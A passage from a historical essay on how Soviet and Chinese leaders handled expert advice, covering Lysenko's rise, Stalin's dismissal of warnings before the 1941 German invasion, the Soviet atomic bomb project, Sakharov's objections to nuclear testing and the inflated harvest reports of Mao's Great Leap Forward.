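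Lysenko's part in Vavilov's fate is clearer. In June 1939 he and Isaak Prezent, the philosopher who had helped him turn his ideas into a general theory, complained to the head of government, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. Borinskaya and colleagues say this complaint prompted the arrest. Medvedev notes that neither Stalin nor Lysenko signed any of the arrest papers, and believes the organisers arranged this to hide their involvement. A court sentenced Vavilov to death in 1941, and the authorities later commuted the sentence to twenty years. He starved to death in Saratov prison in January 1943.

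At least ten other leading researchers from Vavilov's plant institute were shot or died in prison, twelve more spent years in prison or exile, and the new director dismissed more than 26. Opposition continued, although the remaining critics knew what had happened to Vavilov. Universities went on teaching genetics, and after the war biologists and plant breeders sent the party's Central Committee a great many complaints about Lysenko.

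### Bad news for Stalin in 1947 and 1948

In December 1946 Stalin gave Lysenko seed of a branched wheat from Georgia, whose huge ears had impressed him. Lysenko reported poor results to him the following October. The wheat had yielded 500 kilograms per hectare at Odessa, half the average for the region. Frost had destroyed the whole crop near Omsk, and yields near Moscow had ranged from 400 to 3,000 kilograms.

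Stalin therefore had the figures from Lysenko himself. Stalin replied within four days that Lysenko had chosen the wrong places, since Odessa was too dry and Moscow had too little sun. He suggested Kiev or western Ukraine instead, and wrote in the same letter that those who denied the inheritance of acquired traits did not deserve discussion. Ordinary Soviet wheat yielded 700 to 800 kilograms per hectare, but Lysenko went on to promise Stalin 10,000, according to Medvedev, or 15,000, according to Borinskaya and colleagues.

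The next warning came from Yuri Zhdanov, the 28-year-old head of the science section of the party's propaganda department. His father, Andrei Zhdanov, ranked second only to Stalin in the party, and Stalin liked Yuri, who later married Stalin's daughter. On 10 April 1948 Yuri told a meeting of party lecturers that Lysenko had done direct damage by suppressing other approaches, though he also credited Lysenko's school with achievements. He said that this was his personal opinion.

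Lysenko wrote to Stalin to complain, and a month later offered to resign. A minister who attended the Politburo's discussion on 31 May recorded in his diary that Stalin said party members had no right to personal opinions on such matters. Stalin conceded that Lysenko had made mistakes "as a scientist and a human being" and needed supervision, but said that destroying him would help his opponents. The diary, written at the time, indicates that Stalin knew of serious objections to Lysenko and overruled them.

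Stalin then edited the speech that Lysenko was to give to the agricultural academy. Medvedev describes changes throughout its 49 pages. Stalin cut a section on the false foundations of "bourgeois" biology and changed "bourgeois genetics" to "reactionary genetics". He wrote "Ha, ha, ha ... and mathematics? And Darwin?" in the margin beside Lysenko's claim that all science depends on social class. He also added that the Lamarckians had been closer to the truth than their opponents in the debates of the early twentieth century.

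The session opened on 31 July 1948 before about 700 people. The Politburo had already approved the appointment of a group of Lysenko's supporters to the academy, and only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Some of those present still thought the party would leave the question to scientists. Lysenko began his closing remarks, *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), by announcing that "the Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it". Medvedev writes that the committee had done no such thing and that Stalin had told Lysenko to say so. On 7 August *Pravda*, the party newspaper, printed the *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee* (1948), in which Yuri Zhdanov confessed his errors to Stalin.

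Three of the eight defenders of genetics recanted on the spot. All the others did so later except Joseph Rapoport, whom the party expelled. That autumn universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers, 66 of them professors. Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, estimated that several thousand people lost their jobs or were demoted. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and laboratories lost the mutant strains they had built up for research. At least three scientists killed themselves.

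Scientists who kept their posts had to credit their results to Lysenko's theory. Pavel Luk'yanenko, a former student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. He told the 1948 session that his work rested on Lysenko's biology. After that, the leadership mistook good harvests achieved through genetics for evidence that Lysenko's theory worked.

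### Khrushchev and the letter of 1955

Lysenko's position was weakening by the time Stalin died in March 1953. The party had expelled Prezent in 1951, and in 1952 Stalin let a botanical journal publish an attack on Lysenko's ideas about species. But Khrushchev also faced a farm crisis, and Lysenko won him over with new promises of higher yields.

As repression eased under Khrushchev, three biologists sent the Central Committee a long memorandum in October 1955 asking it to end Lysenko's domination of biology. More than 300 scientists signed it or the letters that followed. Lev Landau and Igor Tamm, two of the country's leading physicists, supported the memorandum, as did the heads of the nuclear and space programmes. Because the state needed atomic weapons, physics had escaped a session like that of 1948, and prominent physicists could speak up for biology at less risk than biologists could.

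The letter had a limited effect. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy, and geneticists set up laboratories inside physics institutes, beyond the reach of his followers. But he remained Khrushchev's personal adviser on agriculture, and criticising him was still unsafe. Several other communist states, including China, had adopted his biology by then.

In October 1964 the Central Committee removed Khrushchev, Lysenko's protector, which no party body had been in a position to do to Stalin. In 1965 the Academy of Sciences sent a commission to inspect Lysenko's experimental farm outside Moscow. The commission found that the farm's own records did not support his claims, including those about a dairy herd he had advertised as a breakthrough in breeding cows with richer milk. Inspectors could have checked his claims against the records years earlier, but nobody had dared to order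 an inspection.

Genetics returned to schools and universities, but many of Lysenko's allies kept their posts. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. An unwritten ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s because too many senior people had built their careers on his theory or saved them by publicly agreeing with it.

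### Ideology, belief and rivalry

Borinskaya and colleagues see the 1948 session largely as part of Stalin's effort to subordinate science to ideology, intensified by the Cold War and by a second famine, in 1946–47, for which the government needed someone to blame. Stalin's edits fit poorly with a simple version of this view, because he struck out the most obviously Marxist part of the speech, the claim that science depends on class. Roll-Hansen concludes that Stalin thought Lysenko's biology was true everywhere and expected scientists abroad to eventually accept it.

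Medvedev puts more weight on Stalin's personal convictions. Stalin had held Lamarckian views since at least 1906 and liked to experiment with plants in the greenhouses at his country houses. Molotov recalled a party boss from Georgia who had to eat slice after slice of lemon there while Stalin boasted that he had grown it in Moscow. Medvedev argues that Lysenko invented evidence for what his rulers already believed, rather than bewitching them, as some have suggested. This is the yes-man model, except that Lysenko seems to have shared the belief. The model doesn't fit everything Lysenko did, since he reported the poor yields of 1947 to Stalin.

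Kojevnikov (1998), in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*, starts from the rivalry among scientists. In 1947 and 1948 the party encouraged scholars in every field to hold public debates and criticise their superiors. Lysenko's opponents used the campaign against him, and he answered by presenting himself to Stalin as the spokesman of a persecuted minority. Kojevnikov stresses that such debates could end very differently. In linguistics, the school founded by Nikolai Marr also called itself revolutionary, but it lost to conventional scholars in 1950.

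That comparison seems to strengthen the case for Stalin's own beliefs as the explanation. He intervened in both disputes, and the side he favoured won each time. He had told Lysenko in October 1947 that the future belonged to their side, five months before Yuri Zhdanov's lecture. Rivalry explains how the quarrel reached the Politburo, but by then the outcome was largely settled.

Stalin's Lamarckism cannot explain Lysenko's whole career. Ukrainian officials promoted him before Stalin took notice, and Medvedev attributes Khrushchev's support more to impulsiveness than to any theory of heredity. These patrons all faced food shortages, and Lysenko told them he could end the shortages soon.

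### The damage to harvests

Collectivization, grain seizures and drought account for the famine deaths of 1932–33, when Lysenko's methods were only starting to spread. The evidence does not support blaming him for the Soviet famines. The branched wheat he promoted failed, but mostly on experimental plots.

Nobody can reliably estimate how much grain was lost to vernalization, because farms did not sow untreated strips for comparison, but farms did lose seed and labour to it. Breeders, however, kept supplying good varieties throughout. One speaker in 1948 pointed out that millions of hectares were already planted with wheat and rye that geneticists had developed. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov see Luk'yanenko's success as a sign that the campaign against genetics was less complete than historians had thought.

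The larger loss was probably in crops that Soviet farms could have grown but did not. Vavilov told the 1939 conference that American farmers had sown over 15 million acres with hybrid maize the year before and harvested two and a half million tons more as a result. Breeders make such hybrids by crossing lines inbred for generations, but Lysenko taught that prolonged inbreeding was harmful. The Soviet Union then grew about 5 million acres of maize. At the American rate of gain, hybrids would have added some 830,000 tons a year, although the gain might well have been smaller on drier Soviet farmland.

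## Soviet rulers, the German attack of 1941 and the atomic bomb

Stalin wrote comments on intelligence reports as freely as he did on Lysenko's speech. In 1941 he dismissed accurate warnings that Germany was about to invade. Over the next eight years he received equally accurate advice about the atomic bomb from spies and his own physicists, and he eventually gave the bomb priority over almost everything else in a ruined country. Contradicting him was just as dangerous in both cases, so fear alone cannot explain the different outcomes.

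### Warnings of the German attack

Hitler and Stalin had agreed in 1939 not to attack each other. From the summer of 1940, German divisions gathered near the Soviet border, and reports of a coming invasion reached Moscow from all over Europe and from Japan. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings before the attack on 22 June 1941.

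Several warnings came from agents with excellent access. According to Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*, the Soviet intelligence chief in Prague reported on 17 April that Germany would attack in the second half of June. His source was a senior German officer working undercover as chief engineer at the Škoda works. Richard Sorge, a Soviet agent who worked as a journalist in Tokyo and had the German ambassador's trust, wrote in May that war might begin at the end of that month.

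Evidence also came from the border. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a Russian catalogue of archival papers, lists a 5 June report to Stalin from Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, about German, Hungarian and Romanian troops near the frontier. The library also lists a summary of foreign aircraft crossing the border between 10 and 19 June.

The most precise warning came from Berlin, where Soviet intelligence had agents in the air and economics ministries. Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence, describes it in a memoir excerpted in Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015). On 16 June his Berlin station reported that Hitler had made the final decision to attack on 22 June. Stalin summoned Fitin and his minister for one o'clock the next day. Stalin scrawled an obscenity about the source on the written report and called him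 a "disinformer". There is weaker evidence for a similar remark about a Czech agent's warning in April. Global Village Space quotes Stalin calling the informant "an English provocateur" and ordering his staff to find and punish whoever was responsible.

### Reports withheld and reports disbelieved

Military intelligence was a separate service from Fitin's, and Murphy found that its chief, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that conflicted with Stalin's views. Golikov gave Stalin a summary dated 20 March 1941 that described several possible German plans of attack, one of them close to the real one. But he concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after it had beaten Britain or made peace with it, and that talk of a war that spring was disinformation from British or perhaps even German intelligence.

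Golikov had reason to be careful. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, notes that Stalin's purge of 1937–39 had destroyed most of the intelligence networks and removed many of the best officers. Golikov's predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth and lasted only until 1940. When Golikov was writing in the spring of 1941, he knew that Proskurov had lost the job, but the authorities did not shoot Proskurov until that October.

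Golikov may also have believed his own conclusion. According to a letter printed in Military Review's *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups*, he asked on 3 June for a recount of the German divisions east of the Oder and for any information, "in any form", about German plans for war against the Soviet Union. He is unlikely to have asked if he only wanted to suppress the subject.

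Diplomats also adjusted their reports. Weapons and Warfare recounts that Ivan Maisky, the ambassador in London, had British intelligence on the German build-up but reported on 21 June that he still considered an attack unlikely. Vladimir Dekanozov, the ambassador in Berlin, knew the Kremlin's view and the risk to himself of contradicting it. He finally warned that invasion was imminent, but Stalin seems to have decided that the Germans had fooled the ambassador.

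Stalin still received the essential facts despite these distortions, because Fitin's and Beria's reports did not pass through Golikov's office. Golikov did more harm by giving Stalin a rival interpretation of those facts. In *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the Russian historian Kirill Anderson describes warnings of a June attack alongside military intelligence papers that dismissed such warnings as a British provocation. When his agencies disagreed, Stalin preferred the reports that put the war later. He could take Golikov's agreement as independent support for his own opinion, although Golikov had good reason to agree with him regardless of the evidence.

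### Why Stalin discounted the warnings

Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not turn east until he had settled the war with Britain, and the Germans encouraged this belief. In *Stalin Deceived*, Ziemke describes a German deception plan that offered several false explanations for the troops in the east: Hitler was undecided, the build-up was a feint before an invasion of Britain, it protected the German rear, or it was meant to force large economic and political concessions from Moscow. Murphy also reprints two letters in which Hitler assures Stalin that he is moving troops east to keep them out of range of British bombers. Steury finds the letters hard to dismiss but acknowledges that some will doubt their authenticity.

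If Stalin expected an ultimatum, more reports of German divisions could not change his mind, since Hitler would need the divisions either way. Suppose that in early June he put the chance of an attack at 25% and the chance of a bluff at 75%. Evidence of a build-up that was equally likely in both cases would not change those figures. The absence of German demands was better evidence. If a bluffing Hitler had an 80% chance of presenting his demands by 20 June, their absence by that date should have raised Stalin's estimate of an attack from 25% to about 63%. On 14 June the Soviet news agency announced that Germany had made no demands. The announcement was probably meant to draw a reply from Berlin, but Berlin did not reply.

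Stalin also had grounds for suspecting British warnings. Winston Churchill was fighting Germany almost alone and stood to gain a great deal if the Soviet Union joined the war, so he would have wanted to warn Stalin whether or not an attack was coming. Some warnings also proved wrong about the date. Sorge's date at the end of May passed without an attack. Hitler had told his generals to be ready by 15 May and then postponed the attack, so an agent who reported the original plan correctly looked like an alarmist a few weeks later.

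Steury cautions that some of what Murphy counts as warnings did not point clearly to an invasion. German troop movements in July 1940, for example, may have had nothing to do with one. He still concludes that Soviet intelligence served Stalin well and that Stalin alone was responsible for ignoring it. That verdict is a little hard to reconcile with Golikov's altered reports, but it is right about the main failure, because an honest summary from Golikov would have removed one excuse for disbelief without changing Stalin's theory about Britain.

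Stalin used the intelligence mainly to avoid provoking Hitler. He let German aircraft fly reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory. On 22 June German aircraft destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground, and German troops went on to encircle hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers.

Hitler's intelligence services greatly underestimated the Soviet army before the invasion. In 1942 he told the Finnish commander, Carl Gustav Mannerheim, that if anyone had told him the Soviets had 35,000 tanks, he would have called that person crazy. He added that he would have invaded even if he had known, although the decision would have been harder.

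### Atomic intelligence before Hiroshima

An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that can split other nuclei. In 1940 physicists in several countries were trying to work out how much uranium of the right kind would explode. A bomb would be out of the question if it needed tons. That year Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that kilograms would be enough. In February 1941 the Soviet physicist Viktor Maslov urged the defence commissar to start work on atomic weapons, in the *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), but no weapons project followed.

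The historian David Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Moscow did not act on a British report about the atomic bomb. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists reported that a bomb was feasible, with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and two or three years' work. A Soviet spy sent the report to Moscow, where it arrived in October. The German army was approaching the city, and Beria thought the material from his British agents was so good that it might be a trap.

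Soviet physicists could have helped him judge the British report. Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated, in a paper that went unpublished because of the war, that a bomb would need 10 kilograms, close to the British figure of about 11. The two calculations were not fully independent, because both built on a paper that Peierls had published. Their agreement would still have been a good reason to take the report seriously, but no Soviet nuclear physicist saw the report for about a year.

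Georgii Flerov, a young physicist serving in the army, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing articles on nuclear physics. He concluded, rightly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research. In a 1995 review of Holloway's book on Stalin and the bomb for *The New York Review of Books*, Peierls doubted that the letter would have been enough without the spies' reports from Britain and news of German work. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, find that foreign secrets made the Kremlin take more interest in its own scientists.

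On 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered the Academy of Sciences to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of the work. After reading the British material, he reported that very good physicists had clearly written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

In *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), who are members of the institute that Kurchatov founded, present this as a far-sighted decision by the Soviet leadership. A letter they reproduce is less flattering. In September 1944 Kurchatov wrote frankly to Beria, the head of the secret police, telling him that he had spent a month on 3,000 pages of new intelligence. He described a concentration of scientists and engineers abroad without precedent in the history of science, and called the state of Soviet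 work "completely unsatisfactory". The causes he listed included the lack of unified leadership and other organisations' failure to see the problem's importance.

Beria took over the project that December, and work sped up somewhat. But in May 1945 he and Kurchatov were asking for only about 400 more people. In June the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for Moscow inside the American programme, reported that the Americans planned to test a bomb in July and to use it against Japan if it worked. Even then the leadership did not hurry. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's research, quotes a Soviet intelligence officer's explanation that Beria suspected the enemy of trying to lure the Soviet Union into enormous spending on "work which had no future".

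Accurate advice about the bomb also met disbelief for almost four years. The destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 ended that disbelief. Two weeks later Stalin set up a special committee to run a crash programme, and he told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, many of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

### What made the physicists reliable

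Stalin and Beria could not judge nuclear physics themselves, and they trusted neither their spies nor their scientists. PBS describes Beria's visit to the first Soviet reactor, a few days after it started up in December 1946. The needle on the measuring instrument ran off the scale, but this did not convince Beria, who thought the scientists might be deceiving him. He asked, "Is that all?" and wanted to go closer. When Kurchatov told him it was too dangerous, he became more suspicious.

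Beria could, however, compare the Soviet physicists' work with the Americans'. He ran both the bomb project and the secret police, so he controlled the stolen documents as well as the people who needed them. If Kurchatov's team had proposed a fanciful design or claimed that some step was impossible, the documents might have exposed them. Fuchs and the other spies had never met the Soviet physicists and had nothing to gain by flattering them, so their reports were an independent check on Kurchatov's.

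The scientists also checked the intelligence. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues about the espionage, so he suggested promising ideas at meetings and seminars and let them do their own research. When Fuchs's description of the American plutonium bomb arrived in 1945, Khariton's group tested every part of it, because a mistake or a planted falsehood could have ruined the weapon.

The final check on the bomb project was the test explosion of 29 August 1949, which Beria watched. It released as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT, and a deputy minister's summary could not have disguised a failed test as a success. Lysenko had kept his standing for years by promising future harvests, but even a hostile layman could see whether Kurchatov's bomb had worked.

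Peierls writes that Stalin and Beria had prepared a list of atomic bomb project leaders to arrest if the tests failed. By another account, Beria gave the highest honours to those he would have had shot first if the bomb had failed, though according to Weapons and Warfare, Holloway thinks this story may be apocryphal. Such fear did not make the scientists tell Beria what he wanted to hear, because the test would have exposed any false assurance.

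Advisers aren't always punished when events prove them wrong, though. The German invasion proved Golikov wrong within months, yet his career prospered. Stalin had made the same mistake and could not easily punish him for it without admitting his own. By contrast, if the bomb had failed, the blame would have fallen on the scientists alone.

Stalin's desire for the bomb also mattered. Bad news about a faulty design helped him get it, whereas accepting a warning about Hitler meant giving up the extra time he was counting on to rebuild his army. For example, the Soviet Union developed the hydrogen bomb with little useful help from spies, and a second team of physicists checked the design, as foreign intelligence had done for the first bomb. Kurchatov asked the theoretical physicist Igor Tamm to check the calculations behind a design by Zeldovich's group. Tamm's group, which included the young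 Andrei Sakharov, reported that the design would not work. Sakharov then proposed a different one, which was tested successfully in August 1953.

The leadership was less receptive to advice about what the bomb was for. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of only two scientists on Stalin's special committee, argued for international cooperation on peaceful atomic energy. He was out of the project by 1946, over a disagreement that no test could settle. Carnegie Quarterly links his removal to his views on cooperation, while the historian Alexei Kojevnikov attributes it to a quarrel with Beria over how to run the project.

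### The physics conference of 1949

According to a well-known story, the bomb saved Soviet physics from the fate of genetics. After Lysenko's victory in 1948, officials planned a national conference of physicists for March 1949. Some Marxist philosophers had long attacked quantum mechanics and relativity as "idealist", or roughly, as putting mind before matter. In the story, Kurchatov tells Beria that the bomb depends on both theories, Beria tells Stalin, and Stalin cancels the conference. "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later," Stalin says in the version that Opinion Archives' *Stalin and the Bomb* repeats.

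If this conversation took place, it is a striking example of Stalin giving way to a scientist's warning. Holloway accepts the story. In *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, Vizgin (1999) argues more broadly that physicists used their value to the weapons programme to fend off ideological attacks throughout the 1940s and 1950s.

Kojevnikov, in *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996), searched the archives and found no document to support this account. He found instead a fight over jobs and status. Physicists at Moscow University dominated the 41 long sessions that prepared the conference, and they resented the Academy of Sciences, whose members controlled journals and resources. The draft resolution accused Lev Landau and Abram Ioffe, two of the country's most eminent physicists, of servility to the West, and others of idealism. According to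 Kojevnikov, the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics but not banned any theory.

The party postponed the conference indefinitely, and it never took place. On 2 April 1949 the minister of higher education proposed a new date, 10 May. Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president and a brother of the geneticist who had died in prison, had signed all the earlier proposals but not this one. The party's propaganda chief recommended a postponement without naming a date, and on 9 April the party Secretariat agreed. Vavilov was apparently at the meeting on other business, and Kojevnikov suspects that he quietly arranged the outcome.

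A private talk between Kurchatov and Beria might have left no written trace, so we cannot rule it out from the archives. Kojevnikov himself notes that the organisers never criticised anyone working on the bomb, which fits Vizgin's idea of a shield. But the documents are enough to explain the cancellation without Stalin's intervention, and the anecdote is poor evidence that he could be talked out of an ideological campaign.

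### Sakharov's warning to Khrushchev

By the late 1950s Sakharov, one of the leading designers of Soviet nuclear weapons, had become worried about the tests. Explosions in the atmosphere scatter radioactive material around the world. Sakharov assumed that even a tiny dose of radiation slightly raises the risk of disease, so it would kill some people if enough of them received it. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, he estimated that radioactive carbon from a one-megaton "clean" bomb, designed to leave little debris, would cause 6,600 deaths over the next 8,000 years. In his memoirs, quoted by sakharov.space, he put the toll for test explosions in general at 10,000 deaths per megaton. No individual death could be traced to the tests, and most of his colleagues maintained that they were practically safe.

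In September 1958, during a pause in Soviet testing, Sakharov brought Kurchatov a plan for extending it. The Soviet Union would hold no tests for at least a year, adapt its new weapons so that it could deploy them untested, and invest in computers that could replace some tests with calculations. According to a page of Sakharov's memoirs reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Both Russia and the US need simulation* (2023), Kurchatov broadly agreed and flew to the Crimea to present the plan to Nikita Khrushchev, who was on holiday there. Khrushchev rejected it, and Sakharov heard that Khrushchev no longer trusted Kurchatov after that. Kurchatov's success in giving the Soviet Union its bomb did not protect his standing when he brought unwelcome advice on policy.

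Testing resumed that autumn and then stopped again for almost three years. On 5 July 1961 Khrushchev told a Chinese visitor that he planned to restart it, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (1961). Five days later, by the date in Time's *Sakharov*, he announced the decision to his weapons scientists at the Kremlin. Only Sakharov openly objected, arguing that new tests would add little technically and would damage international security. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev answered him in front of everyone over dinner, telling him to leave politics to the politicians.

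Sakharov kept his post and worked on the tests. On 30 October his team's bomb produced the largest man-made explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. By his general estimate, a test that large would eventually kill half a million people, although this bomb produced unusually little fallout for its size.

Unlike Stalin in 1941, Khrushchev did not doubt his adviser's honesty. He knew the expert who objected was loyal, but went ahead because he wanted something else from the tests. In September he told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that they were an answer to Western threats. When a ruler is well informed but not persuaded, better reporting will not change what he does.

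It is less certain that Khrushchev understood the danger from fallout. Sakharov's reported objections in July were about the tests' technical value and their effect on international relations. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum Conversation NS Khrushchev Prime Minister India Jawaharlal Nehru*, Khrushchev says that, according to scientists, the big bombs would contaminate the air no more than ordinary nuclear explosions. This comparison did not show how many people ordinary explosions would kill. Khrushchev had several scientists to choose from, and on fallout he repeated the view that suited his policy.

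In 1962 Sakharov tried desperately to stop another test, which he thought technically pointless, and failed. He had more success in 1963, when he urged the leadership to accept an American proposal to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in Moscow that year. The American Institute of Physics credits him with convincing the leadership, though his influence is hard to separate from the diplomacy around the decision. The treaty still allowed underground tests, so Khrushchev could prevent most of the fallout without giving up new weapons.

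## False harvests and Lysenkoist farming in Mao's China

In 1958, Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to multiply China's farm and factory output within a few years. Local officials sent up the figures he hoped for, reporting harvests that did not exist. The state collected grain as if the figures were true, and the famine that followed was the deadliest in history.

### Lysenkoism in China

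Lysenko's followers called their doctrine Michurinist biology, after the Russian fruit breeder Ivan Michurin. According to *Michurinist Biology in the People's Republic of China, 1948-1956* (Schneider, 2012), Soviet propaganda agencies exported the doctrine, which reached China in 1948. Luo Tianyu, a veteran communist official, led a team of agriculturalists who spread it through translations and lectures by Soviet visitors. The state gave it a monopoly in 1952.

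C. C. Li, a geneticist who had translated one of Lysenko's books, left Beijing in March 1950 on his way out of China. *In memory of Prof. C. C. Li* quotes his view that a geneticist had to declare loyalty to Lysenkoism or escape.

The monopoly lasted only four years. Long (1993) writes in *The influence of Lysenkoism on China's genetics* that Mao himself prompted the August 1956 symposium in Qingdao, which brought the mostly Western-trained geneticists together with the Michurinists. According to an account on MaizeGDB, a maize genetics database, the terms were that nobody would suffer for his views or be called an American spy. The leader of the Chinese Lysenkoists stayed away. Genetics regained equal standing in China nine years before it did in the Soviet Union.

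The symposium was part of the wider Hundred Flowers policy, under which Mao invited criticism of the party. He received more than he expected, and in June 1957 he turned on the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that the party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists" and sent many of them to labour camps and collective farms. Criticising the state's grain purchases was one of the main grounds for the label. Borinskaya and colleagues note that geneticists were among the scientists who suffered. When the Great Leap began, China again had geneticists in official posts, but they had just seen people punished for speaking freely when invited to.

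### Close planting and deep ploughing

In 1958 Mao put close planting and deep ploughing on a list of eight measures for raising yields. Close planting, which meant sowing far more seed on the same land, fitted Lysenko's false claim that plants of one species do not compete. Crowded seedlings shade one another and run short of water and nutrients, so many die or produce little grain.

Close planting also used up food as seed. Suppose a farmer normally sows 120 kilograms of wheat on a hectare and harvests 1,500. If he sows three times as much and harvests the same amount, the harvest looks normal, but the extra seed has used up 240 kilograms of grain, equal to 16% of his crop.

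Deep ploughing can help on some land. It can break up a hard layer that blocks roots, and in one 35-year trial it raised grain yields by about 10%. On other land it buries the fertile topsoil under poorer soil. It also takes a lot of work, since turning a hectare to a depth of 50 centimetres moves 5,000 cubic metres of earth, compared with 2,000 at 20 centimetres. Chinese farmers had few tractors, so they did much of this work by hand, at a time when officials were also moving farm workers into industry.

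The law of diminishing returns holds that each extra bag of seed or day of work on a field eventually adds less to the harvest than the one before. In October 1958, the official English-language weekly Peking Review (1958) announced that China's experience had put "the last nail in the coffin" of this "bourgeois" law.

It is hard to say how much these methods reduced grain output. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites an earlier analysis by Li and Yang that attributes the fall in output to bad weather, the diversion of labour from farming, and excessive grain seizures that left farm workers weak the next year. Lysenkoist methods probably made the harvests worse, but they cannot account for the whole famine.

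### How the false harvests grew

On 8 June 1958, Suiping county in Henan province announced a wheat yield equal to about 15,800 kilograms per hectare. Four days later it announced 26,500. That was more than thirty times an ordinary Soviet yield, and no wheat field anywhere has produced as much since. According to an essay published by Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, the second announcement gave rise to the phrase "launching a satellite", which referred to the Soviet Sputnik and meant reporting a record crop.

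Other counties had to respond, because an official who reported an ordinary harvest while a neighbouring county claimed a huge one looked incompetent or, after the events of 1957, hostile to Mao's policy. The researchers He and Wu searched *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, for the years 1954 to 1961 and found 1,888 high-yield figures from 865 counties, most of them announced between 1958 and 1960. They note that Mao praised the record-breakers because he needed their results to silence colleagues who doubted his plan.

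This resembles the yes-man model, except that a harvest can be weighed. But Meng and colleagues report that the government often needed more than twelve months to establish what a region had produced, and by then it had already collected the next year's grain.

The state based the amount of grain it took on the harvest that officials reported. He and Wu write that the central government told officials to collect 80 to 90% of the surplus, the grain left after a village had met its own needs. Suppose a village harvests 100 tons and needs 70 for food, seed and animals. If its officials report the truth, the state takes 85% of the 30-ton surplus, or 25.5 tons, and leaves 74.5. If they report 150 tons, the surplus on paper is 80 tons, so the state takes 68 and leaves 32, less than half of what the village needs.

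Officials who could not find the grain accused farmers of hiding it. They ransacked homes, detained and interrogated heads of households, and withheld rations. Some may have believed the accusation. Meng and colleagues note that before the Leap, local leaders had often underreported their grain to keep some for their villages or themselves, and the government had campaigned against this. Officials could therefore mistake a true report of a shortage for more underreporting.

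Officials in Beijing added up the local figures. According to *The Great Famine*, the upheaval had effectively dismantled the statistical service, and the leadership believed the total. The table gives the national figures in millions of tons.

| Harvest year | Reported at the time | Revised later | Taken by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 185 | 195 | 48 |
| 1958 | 375 | 200 | 59 |
| 1959 | 270 | 170 | 67 |

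The last column includes grain that the state later sold back to the countryside. Between 1957 and 1959 the real harvest fell by 13%, while the amount the state took rose by 40%. In 1959 the state took 40% of the real harvest, but only about a quarter of the reported harvest, much the same share as in 1957.

Some evidence against the claimed record harvest was public. Time reported that Chinese cities had cut grain rations just after the government claimed that output had doubled. The government nevertheless raised grain exports from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 4.1 million in 1959. At 165 kilograms a person, roughly a subsistence ration, the 1959 exports would have fed about 25 million people for a year.

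The state had corrected a smaller mistake of this kind a few years earlier. *大躍進中的糧食問題*, a Chinese history of grain policy during the Leap, describes how the government caused hunger in the countryside by taking about 3.5 million tons too much grain in 1954–55, then reduced its purchases for the next two years. In 1957 Mao warned party members against "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain, but he did not recognise the same danger two years later.

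Villages went short of food partly because of false reports, but also because the leadership accepted some rural hunger in order to build industry. The same history quotes Liu Shaoqi, one of the most senior leaders, explaining in 1962 that if farmers ate their fill before selling, nothing would be left for workers, teachers, scientists or the army. The false figures concealed how much hunger this policy was causing.

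### Qian Xuesen's arithmetic

Four days after Suiping's second announcement, Qian Xuesen, the country's best-known scientist, published an article called "How much grain can a *mu* produce?" (A *mu* is a fifteenth of a hectare.) Qian had worked on rockets in the United States until officials there accused him of communist sympathies. He returned to China in 1955 and took charge of its missile research.

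His article started from the sunlight that falls on a field. He assumed that plants could make use of 30% of its energy, that they would turn 30% of that into plant matter, and that a fifth of the plant matter would be edible grain. He concluded that the land could yield more than twenty times the 2,000 or so *jin* per *mu* that counties were then claiming, and added that this was not empty talk. (A *jin* is half a kilogram.)

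A second article gave the calculation in more detail. If plants converted all the sunlight that reached one *mu* in a year, they would make 940,000 *jin* of carbohydrate. Qian thought they might convert a sixth of it. He halved the result because only half of a cereal plant is grain, took off a quarter for cloudy days and a third for the cold season, and arrived at 39,000 *jin* of grain per *mu*, or about 290,000 kilograms per hectare.

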